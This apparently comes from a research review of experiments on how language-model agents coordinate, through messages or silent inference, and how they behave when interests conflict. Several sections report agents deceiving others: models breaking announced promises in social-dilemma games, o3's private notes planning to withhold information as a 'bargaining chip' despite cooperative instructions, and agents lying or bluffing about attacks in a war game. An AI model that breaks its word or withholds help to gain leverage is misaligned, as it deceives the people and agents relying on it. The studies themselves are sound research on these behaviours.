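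The researchers scored these joint jobs separately from ordinary progress. They then removed one aid at a time on the hardest setting: messages, a private scratchpad, or the reasoning a model does before it acts. They could switch off Gemma's reasoning but only reduce Gemini's. Scores are percentages of the maximum reward.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro, joint jobs | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary progress | Gemma 4 31B, joint jobs | Gemma 4 31B, ordinary progress |
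|---|---|---|---|---|
| All aids | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| No messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| No scratchpad | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Reduced or no reasoning | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

The agents did worse at joint work without messages than without either of the other two aids. Without messages, Gemini's score on joint jobs fell by 70% and Gemma's by 57%, while their ordinary progress changed much less.

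The agents in Tessera and colleagues' study mainly used messages to declare intentions and give instructions. Another language model classified a sample of 2,375 messages from all three difficulty levels. About 39% of Gemini's messages proposed or mentioned a shared target, 41% told a teammate what to do, and 36% dealt with timing. The figures for Gemma were 31%, 31% and 22%. In one of its first messages, a Gemini agent chose a tree that needed three agents, gave each teammate a side to stand on and told them to wait until everyone was ready. On the hardest setting, fewer than 2% of either model's messages contained a question.

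The agents also kept making inferences about each other. About two-thirds of both models' reasoning included a conclusion about what a teammate wanted, knew or would do next, compared with 6% of Gemini's messages and 2% of Gemma's. The agents drew some of these conclusions from messages and some from behaviour. They still used theory of mind when they had a channel, as people who think communication depends on inference would expect.

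The silent teams could rely only on inference, and they did far worse than the teams that could send messages. But the researchers didn't tell the silent teams to predict their teammates' actions, and didn't analyse how they tried to coordinate. The messages also mixed intentions, orders, timing and facts, so the difference in performance doesn't show how much declaring intentions helped.

Having a communication channel doesn't guarantee good coordination. GPT-5.4 came second among the 13 models on ordinary progress but scored only 4.2% on joint jobs, even with messages. All six teams of three different models also did worse on joint jobs than the same models did in teams of identical copies, by an average of 3.3 points. Tessera and colleagues suggest that different models may have to adjust to each other's ways of communicating and planning. If so, they start with less common ground than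 copies of one model do.

### When a hint has to say more than it states

The cooperative card game Hanabi restricts talk so much that players must infer most of what a message means. Each player sees everyone's cards except her own. Together they try to build five stacks, one of each colour, in order from 1 to 5. They can tell a teammate only which of her cards have a certain colour or number, and these hints are limited.

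Suppose a player's teammate tells her at the start of a game that one of her cards is a 1. Every stack begins with a 1, so she can conclude that her teammate wants her to play it, even though she hasn't been told its colour or what to do with it.

*LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models in teams of five. Whenever an agent gave a hint, it also recorded its reason and how it expected the teammate to understand the hint. The teammate recorded its own interpretation, and another language model judged how well the statements matched. Game scores correlated more strongly with how well a model's agents understood the reasons for hints (0.76) than with how well they predicted a teammate's interpretation (0.58).

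Liang and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on how well models interpret their partners before turning to higher-order reasoning. But with only 14 models, the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance, and better models may be better at both understanding hints and playing the game. Understanding hints was also not enough to play well. Llama 3.3 70B scored 82 out of 100 for understanding hints but averaged 7 out of 100 in the game, while QwQ-32B scored 84 and averaged 28. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier.

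These scores also concern only hints, and skill at interpreting messages may not carry over to reading someone who isn't trying to communicate.

### Thinking one step further than the partner

Agents that can't exchange messages may fail to coordinate because both reason about each other in the same way. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a simple game. Two agents each choose A or B in each of 15 rounds. They get 5 points each if their choices differ and nothing if they match, so each can earn at most 75. In one version, each agent remembers only its partner's last choice.

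The agents differed in how many steps of reasoning they did. Suppose both have just chosen A. A level-0 agent responds to its partner's last choice, so it switches to B. A level-1 agent expects its partner to be level 0 and to switch, so it stays with A. A level-2 agent expects its partner to be level 1 and to stay, so it switches to B.

| Levels of the two agents | What they do after both choose A | Points each after 15 rounds |
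|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Both switch | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | Both stay | 0 |
| 2 and 2 | Both switch | 0 |
| 0 and 2 | Both switch | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | Only the level-0 agent switches | 75 |
| 1 and 2 | Only the level-2 agent switches | 75 |

Pairs succeed when one agent thinks exactly one step further than the other. Making a level-1 agent more sophisticated can therefore ruin its cooperation with a level-0 partner. The same pattern appeared when two agents had to pass each other on a small grid. Pairs one level apart averaged six to eight moves to finish, while most others averaged close to the limit of 30.

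Mu and colleagues then built an agent that tracks which level best predicts its partner's choices and responds to that level. It averaged at least 70 points with every fixed partner. But two such agents scored zero when they played each other and both always responded to the level that had predicted best so far. A version that chose partly at random averaged 68 with a copy of itself when each remembered only the last choice.

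This failure matters because copies of one program are likely to be paired in practice. One agent could avoid it by announcing "I'll take A", since its partner would have good reason to believe it and take B. Mu and colleagues didn't allow announcements, so their results don't show whether language models would reliably coordinate this way.

Mismatched reasoning does less harm when more than one reply works. With a third option and more random choices by the model, pairs that weren't one reasoning level apart averaged between 41 and 66 points when they remembered only the last choice. Some pairs that were one level apart did worse than before.

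### Agreeing on what stands out

Sometimes agents have to make the same choice. If two people will win a prize for naming the same number from 1 to 100, they often choose 1, 50 or 100. Schelling called such choices focal points because they stand out even though the rules don't favour them.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had used with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants had to pick any answer, guess what someone else would pick, or try to match another person's answer. The score was the chance that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and complete agreement on a four-option question scores 4.

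When the aim was to match choices, models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. The models tended to choose options that were central in some way, while people also used cultural associations. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant option raised their performance to or above the human level. More reasoning didn't help. One model often produced a long argument and then took the first option, although the researchers had shuffled the order.

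The models' advantage over people was greatest when the instruction was only to pick an answer, with nobody to match. Their agreement may therefore come more from similar training than from inference about a partner. Models also agreed more within a family than across families. This similarity may help models coordinate well in silence, but it helps little with a partner who finds different things obvious.

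### Agents that don't answer

A communication channel is useless if the agent with the information doesn't share it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten copies of a model different pieces of information and had them work on tasks that each needed four pieces. A public directory showed who held each piece. An agent lost nothing by sending a piece, and it kept its own copy. The instructions were to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue, though each agent's own revenue came only from tasks it submitted itself.

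A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits tasks immediately completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The table shows how close five of the eight models came to that total. Yadav and colleagues also automated either the requests or the replies so that they could tell apart unwillingness to help and poor execution.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
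|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

o3 could do the work almost perfectly when replies were automatic, but the group achieved very little when o3 had to supply the replies itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, answered requests fairly well but was bad at asking and submitting. General ability didn't predict the results. The weaker o3-mini reached 50% of the possible total, three times as much as o3.

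About 39% of o3's private notes contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. In one, it called a piece "a great bargaining chip", although there was nothing to gain by bargaining. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote no such notes. A model's notes may justify a choice without having caused it, but these notes were consistent with what the agents did.

Small changes to incentives and instructions raised output considerably. Giving the sender a bonus worth 10% of a task nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the possible total. Spelling out when to ask, send and submit doubled GPT-5 mini's output, to about 77% of the possible total. These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may be more willing to share. But the experiment separates agents' ability to communicate from their tendency to do so, and developers who build only the ability can't count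 on agents to use it for the group.

### The missing comparison

In these experiments, messages about who would do what and when produced the largest measured benefit, provided agents were willing to send them. Silent inference worked well when agents could see each other, when they reasoned to suitable depths, or when the same choice seemed obvious to both, but badly when they had to guess the next action of an unpredictable partner.

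None of the six studies compares silent prediction with declared intention in the same task. Szlatincsán and colleagues asked agents for predictions but allowed no declarations. Tessera and colleagues allowed declarations, but their silent teams had no instruction to predict. The household tasks could accommodate both, with three groups of agents:

- In one group, each agent would predict its partner's next action from what it had seen.
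- In another, each agent would announce its next action to its partner.
- In a third, the system would secretly tell each agent what its partner had chosen to do next.

If agents coordinated much better with secret information about their partners than with their own predictions, inaccuracy would be the problem with silent inference, and stronger models might overcome it. If announcements worked better still, part of their value would come from both agents knowing what had been said, which even perfect prediction can't provide.

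Such a test would also have to check whether agents do what they announce. The household agents choose one action at a time, so an agent carrying a plate may not yet have decided what to do next. If it announces a plan and then changes it, the announcement could mislead its partner as badly as a wrong prediction would.

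## Which route is exploited when interests conflict?

An agent that announces one plan and follows another may have changed its mind, but when its interests conflict with its partner's, it may have lied. A rival can exploit open communication by making false promises, or use silent inference to predict an agent's next move. As in the test for cooperation bias, the partner's payoff matters as well as the joint payoff.

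### Reading a rival's next move

In rock–paper–scissors, as in matching pennies, a player with habits can lose to an opponent who notices them. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) simulated rock–paper–scissors, two five-move versions of it, and a bidding game to find out how much an agent gains by reasoning about its opponent's reasoning.

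The agents had different orders of theory of mind, similar to the levels of reasoning in Mu and colleagues' coordination game. A zero-order agent expects its opponent to repeat its past behavior, and each higher order adds one step of reasoning.

Suppose Carla is a zero-order player who remembers only the last round, and David is a first-order player. David plays rock. Carla expects rock again and plays paper, but David foresees this and plays scissors. She now expects scissors and plays rock, so he plays paper. The game is zero-sum, and he can win every round this way without telling her anything.

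In matches of 20 rounds, first-order agents won almost every round against zero-order opponents when both sides learned quickly. They won less against slow learners, which retain old evidence and often don't strongly favor any move, making them harder to predict. Second-order agents beat first-order ones nearly as clearly. Third-order agents had only a small advantage over second-order ones, and fourth-order agents gained no further benefit in rock–paper–scissors, where the faster learner usually won.

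Opponents were also harder to exploit when they had more than one good reply. In one of the five-move versions, each move lost to two others, so even an agent that knew which move its opponent expected couldn't tell which of the two replies the opponent would choose. Players can protect themselves completely by choosing at random, but then they can't exploit others. In programming competitions, random players earn only average scores. The program that won the first international competition in 2000 looked for patterns in its opponent's moves and allowed for the possibility that the opponent was doing the same.

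De Weerd and colleagues used games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, so they couldn't have found a joint gain. They found that silent modelling can move a lot of payoff from one player to the other, and that how much depends on the difference in skill. If two players reason and learn equally well, neither can expect to win a symmetric game, which fits the argument that coercive skills cancel out when everyone has them.

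### The same skill in a cooperative game

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij report a second set of simulations, in which similar agents had a shared goal, in *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*. A sender and a receiver each have a token in the centre of a three-by-three board, and only the sender knows where both tokens should finish. The sender moves his token first, then the receiver moves hers. His route is his only way to tell her where to go. If they fail, she doesn't learn where she should have gone.

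Each pair played until it had succeeded with all 56 possible pairs of targets. The table shows the average number of failures before then.

| | Zero-order receiver | First-order receiver | Second-order receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order sender | 771 | 49 | 290 |
| First-order sender | 221 | 139 | 108 |
| Second-order sender | 258 | 52 | 144 |

Two zero-order agents did worse than they would have by guessing, because they misunderstood each other's mistakes. Suppose the sender moves right, up, left and left to indicate square 3, but the receiver goes to square 6. The sender concludes that this route sends the receiver to square 6 and uses it the next time he wants her there, but she has concluded that it doesn't mean square 6 and goes somewhere else.

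A first-order receiver considers what the sender was trying to achieve. If he uses a new route, for example, she infers that he doesn't mean a target they already have a working signal for. This reasoning cut failures from 771 to 49. But failures rose to 139 when the sender also became first-order, so more sophisticated reasoning by one partner made both worse off. The language models that had to choose different options without talking had a similar problem when both partners reasoned to the same depth.

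Human senders in this game usually move through the receiver's target on the way to their own. When the simulated senders preferred such routes, a zero-order sender paired with a first-order receiver failed only seven times, and a second-order sender paired with a first-order receiver never failed.

These simulations support the view that theory of mind is dual-use, since both players gained from it in the cooperative game, while every gain in the competitive ones was the opponent's loss. However, the sender in the cooperative game wanted the receiver to understand him, so the result doesn't show that agents benefit when others read them without their knowledge. The agents also followed simple fixed rules, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about language models.

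### Promises among strangers and neighbours

People often cooperate more if they can talk first, even when nobody can enforce what they say. Song, Shen and Han (2025) review the evidence from economic experiments in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*. Among anonymous strangers who meet only once, the benefit of talk often fades as people play further rounds with new partners, but it tends to last when the same people play together repeatedly. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, confirm this pattern across different kinds and timings of communication.

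Song and colleagues built a model to explain why talk should help at all. Players first decide whether to signal that they intend to cooperate, and then play a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The model has four strategies:

- Unconditional cooperators always signal and always cooperate.
- Conditional cooperators signal, but cooperate only if the other player signals too.
- Silent defectors never signal and never cooperate.
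- Liars signal and then defect.

Conditional cooperators and liars have a small deduction from their scores for the extra thought their strategies require. The table shows the score of the player named in each row if this deduction is 0.1, mutual cooperation is worth 1 before the deduction, a cooperator loses 0.2 against a defector, and the defector gains 1.2.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Conditional cooperator | Silent defector | Liar |
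|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Conditional cooperator | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Silent defector | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Liar | 1.1 | 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Players tend to copy strategies that earn more. If anyone can meet anyone, a liar earns 1.1 from a conditional cooperator, who earns only 0.9 from another conditional cooperator. Lying therefore earns more as long as there are enough cooperators to deceive. When few are left, a defector earns more by staying silent, which avoids the 0.1 deducted for the extra thought that lying takes. In the simulations, silent defectors took over when players strongly preferred the more successful strategies. Without this deduction, liars took over instead.

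Cooperation did better when Song and colleagues put 40,000 players on a grid and let each deal only with four neighbours. Conditional cooperators can then form clusters and earn 0.9 from each other, while a silent defector next to them earns nothing. Liars can invade such a cluster, but silent defectors can then replace the liars, and conditional cooperators can replace the silent defectors. With the payoffs in the table, all three strategies survived together. At costs between about 0.16 and 0.26, liars died out, and conditional cooperators, unconditional cooperators and silent defectors survived.

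At this level of temptation, liars still dominated the grid when their extra thought carried no payoff penalty, so cooperators in this model needed more than a fixed set of neighbours. When the penalty rose above about 0.27, silent defectors took over because conditional cooperation was too heavily penalised. The players do not remember who lied to them, so the model leaves out reputation, which probably explains some of the lasting benefit of talk in experiments with people.

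### When researchers assign the promise

Language models often break promises when doing so benefits them. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) presented nine models with six games for three to five players. They told each model what it and the others had publicly announced, then asked what it would actually do. On average, the models' choices differed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

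Shi and colleagues assigned these announcements to the models so that every model would face the same situations, and instructed the models to maximise their own payoffs. A model might not treat an announcement it didn't choose as a promise, so the result doesn't establish how often models lie about their own plans.

It also matters who gains from a broken promise. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap meal costs 2 and gives 5 units of pleasure, while an expensive one costs 8 and gives 10. If all five order cheap meals, each gains 3 after paying. If one breaks a promise to order cheaply and orders an expensive meal, everyone's share of the bill rises from 2 to 3.2. That person then gains 6.8, the others gain 1.8 each, and the group's total gain falls from 15 to 14.

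In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a volunteer gets 0 and everyone else gets 1, but all players get −5 if nobody volunteers. If two players have promised to volunteer, one can back out and gain 1 without hurting anyone, but if only one has promised, backing out leaves every player with −5.

Shi and colleagues sorted broken promises by their effects and measured how often models broke them in each way when the game allowed it.

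| Effect of breaking the promise | How often models did it when they could |
|---|---|
| The agent gains and the group doesn't lose | 72.9% |
| The agent gains and the group loses | 38.4% |
| The agent doesn't gain but the group does | 27.7% |
| Neither the agent nor the group gains | 19.3% |

Models were about half as likely to take a profitable deviation if it hurt the group. But these effects come from calculations that assume everyone else keeps their word. Only one model made a decision in each scenario, and no other player responded.

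That assumption can hide serious harm when several agents think alike and each makes a deviation that looks harmless on its own. Suppose two of three players have promised to volunteer, and each backs out 70% of the time, close to the average rate for deviations that seem to hurt nobody. Both will back out 49% of the time, leaving the group without a volunteer. Overall, each of the two averages about −2.2 and the third player about −1.9. If both had kept their promises, they would have got 0 each and the third player would have got 1.

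Another language model read the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken promises. For most models, the majority of explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise, and many didn't mention the announcement. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly pursuing payoffs without reflecting on their promises. But the models may have recognised the conflict without writing about it, and they had little reason to discuss an announcement somebody else had chosen for them.

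### When agents make their own promises

In a sequel, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents choose what to announce. Groups of five agents, using GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, agents privately wrote down what they planned to do and say, announced their intentions in turn, and then chose their actions. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each other.

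The rate of broken promises ranged from 0% for Claude in one game to 98.6% for Llama in another. Each model's rate also varied widely between games. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its promises in the Diner's Dilemma but only 15.3% in the Weakest Link game, where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort.

In the games where models broke the most promises, over 90% of the breaks matched the agents' private plans. GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma was an exception, with only 4.5% planned in advance. These figures depend on what the models wrote, which may not reflect how they reached their decisions. The planning prompt also had separate questions about what the agent intended to do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

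Broken promises didn't always harm others. In all-Llama groups, agents playing the Diner's Dilemma usually said they would order expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones. They broke 98.4% of their promises and together earned nearly the maximum possible for five diners. GPT-5.2 agents broke nearly as many promises but always ended up with expensive meals, so counting lies would barely distinguish the two groups.

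The differences mattered more when Shi and colleagues mixed the models. The table gives average payoffs per round in the Diner's Dilemma. In the mixed groups, the lone agent announces its intention first.

| Group | Lone agent | Each other agent | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Llama agents | – | 2.99 | 14.95 |
| Five GPT agents | – | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| One Llama and four GPT agents | 0.82 | 2.37 | 10.30 |
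| One Llama and four Claude agents | 0.02 | 2.62 | 10.50 |
| One Claude and four GPT agents | 2.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 |

The lone Llama agents did much worse than their companions, and the difference lasted all ten rounds. Yet the group's joint payoff was slightly higher than when everyone ordered expensive meals, so someone who looked only at that total would see a small improvement.

If four diners order expensive meals, the fifth gets 2 by doing the same and −1.8 by ordering a cheap one. On that basis, Llama's average payoffs suggest that it ordered cheap meals in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude. The other agents' payoffs fit these estimates.

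Llama could have protected itself in either group by always ordering the expensive meal, which pays at least 2 whatever the others do. Like choosing at random in rock–paper–scissors, this guarantees a safe payoff without requiring any understanding of the opponent. Llama was free to ignore the other agents' promises, but this didn't help because it didn't ignore them consistently, even after seeing the agents break their word.

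Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treated them as non-binding. When the others promised to order cheap meals, Llama often ordered one, but the others did not. Letting Llama announce last lowered its average payoff further, from 0.82 to 0.23 with GPT and from 0.02 to −0.10 with Claude.

But Llama may also have tended to order cheap meals in general. In its own groups it did so almost every time, even though the other agents had announced expensive ones. If it had the same tendency in the mixed groups, the others could have profited from it without saying anything. All the mixed groups made announcements, so the experiment doesn't show how much of Llama's loss came from believing them. Testing a mixed group that couldn't communicate would help to settle this.

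The large losses also occurred in only one kind of game, the Diner's Dilemma, where an agent that orders a cheap meal directly reduces what the others pay. The gaps were at most 0.45 in the Public Goods game, where agents contribute to a shared pool, and smaller still in the Weakest Link game, the Volunteer's Dilemma and a game about avoiding a crowded bar.

Playing repeated rounds made some agents more honest. Claude agents playing together in the Diner's Dilemma all broke their promises in the first round, but only 6% did in the second and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT's rate of broken promises rose from 10% to more than 30% within a few rounds.

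Greater honesty didn't always lead to cooperation. In mixed groups of Claude and GPT, most agents began by promising to order cheap meals and then ordering expensive ones. By the fourth round, they were truthfully saying they would order expensive ones. Their average trust rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but they still earned 2 each when they could all have earned 3.

### Do the words themselves matter?

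Short messages had a much better effect in experiments with small models. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested open models with seven to nine billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Two copies of a model played one of four games for ten rounds, either in silence or exchanging one-sentence messages before each round.

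The four games ranged from the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has a strong conflict of interest, to Harmony, in which cooperation is best for each player whatever the other does. The other two were the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift, which has the same ranking of outcomes as Chicken. Action A was the cooperative choice in each game.

Agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. With messages, they also chose A together more often, and average payoffs rose in all four games, by between 0.40 and 1.04 points per agent per round on a scale where the best outcome is worth 5. Because copies of the same model played symmetric games, agents and their partners gained equally on average, but one agent could still have exploited the other in some pairs.

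However, much of the improvement may have come from correcting frequent switching between actions, which had little to do with conflicting interests. Two of the models, Qwen and Granite, switched actions more than 90% of the time when they couldn't talk. In silent games of Harmony, both agents in 591 of Qwen's 600 pairs alternated between A and B in every round, although A was always better.

The same habit lowered payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents that alternate in step between A and B get 3 each when they choose A and 1 each when they choose B, for an average of 2. They would average 3 by always choosing A. A message that makes both agents stick to A therefore raises each agent's average payoff by 1, even if neither has learned anything about the other's intentions.

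The effect also varied between models. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but by only 15 in Gemma and 8 in Falcon. Messages clearly increased switching in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and all five had a social or team setting.

To test whether the content of the messages mattered, Lorè and colleagues took records of games with messages, replaced the latest message with unrelated placebo text, and measured how likely the model was to choose A in each round. If the model would choose A with probability 0.9 in two successive rounds, it has an 18% chance of making different choices in them. If it is undecided both times, with a probability of 0.5, the chance is 50%. If its probability of choosing A falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the chance is 82%.

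The table shows how much each kind of text reduced this expected switching, in percentage points, compared with no message. Negative numbers mean switching increased.

| Text the model saw | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Placebo text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Placebo text presented as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

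Only Qwen benefited clearly more from a real message than from placebo text. Falcon did about as well with either, and Granite did better with the placebo, so some of the steadying effect came from having any text at all. The placebo mainly made Qwen more decided within each round, while real messages also made its preferences change less between rounds.

Content mattered more when the text was presented as coming from the model's partner. Placebo text presented this way made all four models less steady than no message did, and real messages worked better than the placebo in each. This suggests that the models weren't reacting only to the format of a message.

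Even so, the useful content may have given a model little information about its particular partner. Qwen was just as steady when Lorè and colleagues presented its own message to it as its partner's. The two agents were copies, so their messages were probably similar, but a sensible sentence about the game may have been enough to keep Qwen steady.

The models did take their partner's behaviour into account. In Gemma, a selfish message and a message about mutual benefit had opposite effects on steadiness depending on whether the partner had just chosen A or B. Silent inference therefore shaped how the model responded to open communication.

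In a final experiment, Lorè and colleagues examined the internal activity of Qwen and Falcon as they played the Prisoner's Dilemma. They found a pattern that distinguished messages about mutual benefit from selfish ones. When they removed it from one of Qwen's later layers, switching rose from 6% to 70%. The models' behaviour thus depended on something related to the messages' content, but the researchers didn't remove random patterns for comparison, so removing some other pattern might have been just as disruptive.

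These results don't show how much of the fall from 63.8% to 18.9% came from the content of the messages, because no pair played a full game with placebo messages. The effect of the latest message can also differ greatly from the effect of a whole conversation. The latest real message barely affected Granite, yet messages cut its switching by 74 points over complete games. Earlier messages, or the model's own words, may account for most of that reduction.

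These results are consistent with the two studies of broken promises. An agent can become steadier after exchanging messages without doing what it said it would do, and Lorè and colleagues didn't measure whether agents kept their promises. They also paired identical small models, which avoided the differences in interpretation that may have hurt Llama.

### Seeing weakness and announcing attacks

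*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a war game in which both kinds of information play a role. Language-model agents build industry and military forces while drawing on a shared natural environment, and they all lose if they destroy it. Each turn, an agent can attack one other agent, and it wins if it has more military units. For example, an attacker with five units beats a defender with three, loses three of its own, and can seize up to two units of industry.

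In some versions, agents could see their neighbours' resources. This made attacks more common, as one might expect when attackers can tell which neighbours are weaker. But it also left more of the environment intact and made agents more likely to survive together. The same information may help potential victims see threats, so more attacks don't necessarily leave agents worse off overall.

Agents could also declare whom they planned to attack. These declarations reduced the risk of extinction but not conflict, even though some were lies. Some agents lied even without permission to do so. Explicit permission made deception more common, but mostly as bluffs and diversions and much less as direct betrayal of another agent.

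Some agents also received a record of how well their neighbours' past declarations had matched their actions. Bhandary and colleagues report that this reputation record, together with information about the current state of the environment, reduced environmental damage. Agents that knew the state of the environment also lied less.

These results are harder to apply elsewhere because the game was unusual. The researchers told agents that green energy could restore the environment, when it could only slow the damage, so some of the agents' choices may have been reasonable responses to false information.

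Seeing a neighbour's resources also differs from silently inferring its intentions, because the game gave agents this information directly. If agents also had to predict their neighbours' plans, researchers could trace each successful attack to what the attacker had inferred or what the victim had believed, and measure how much victims lost through each route.
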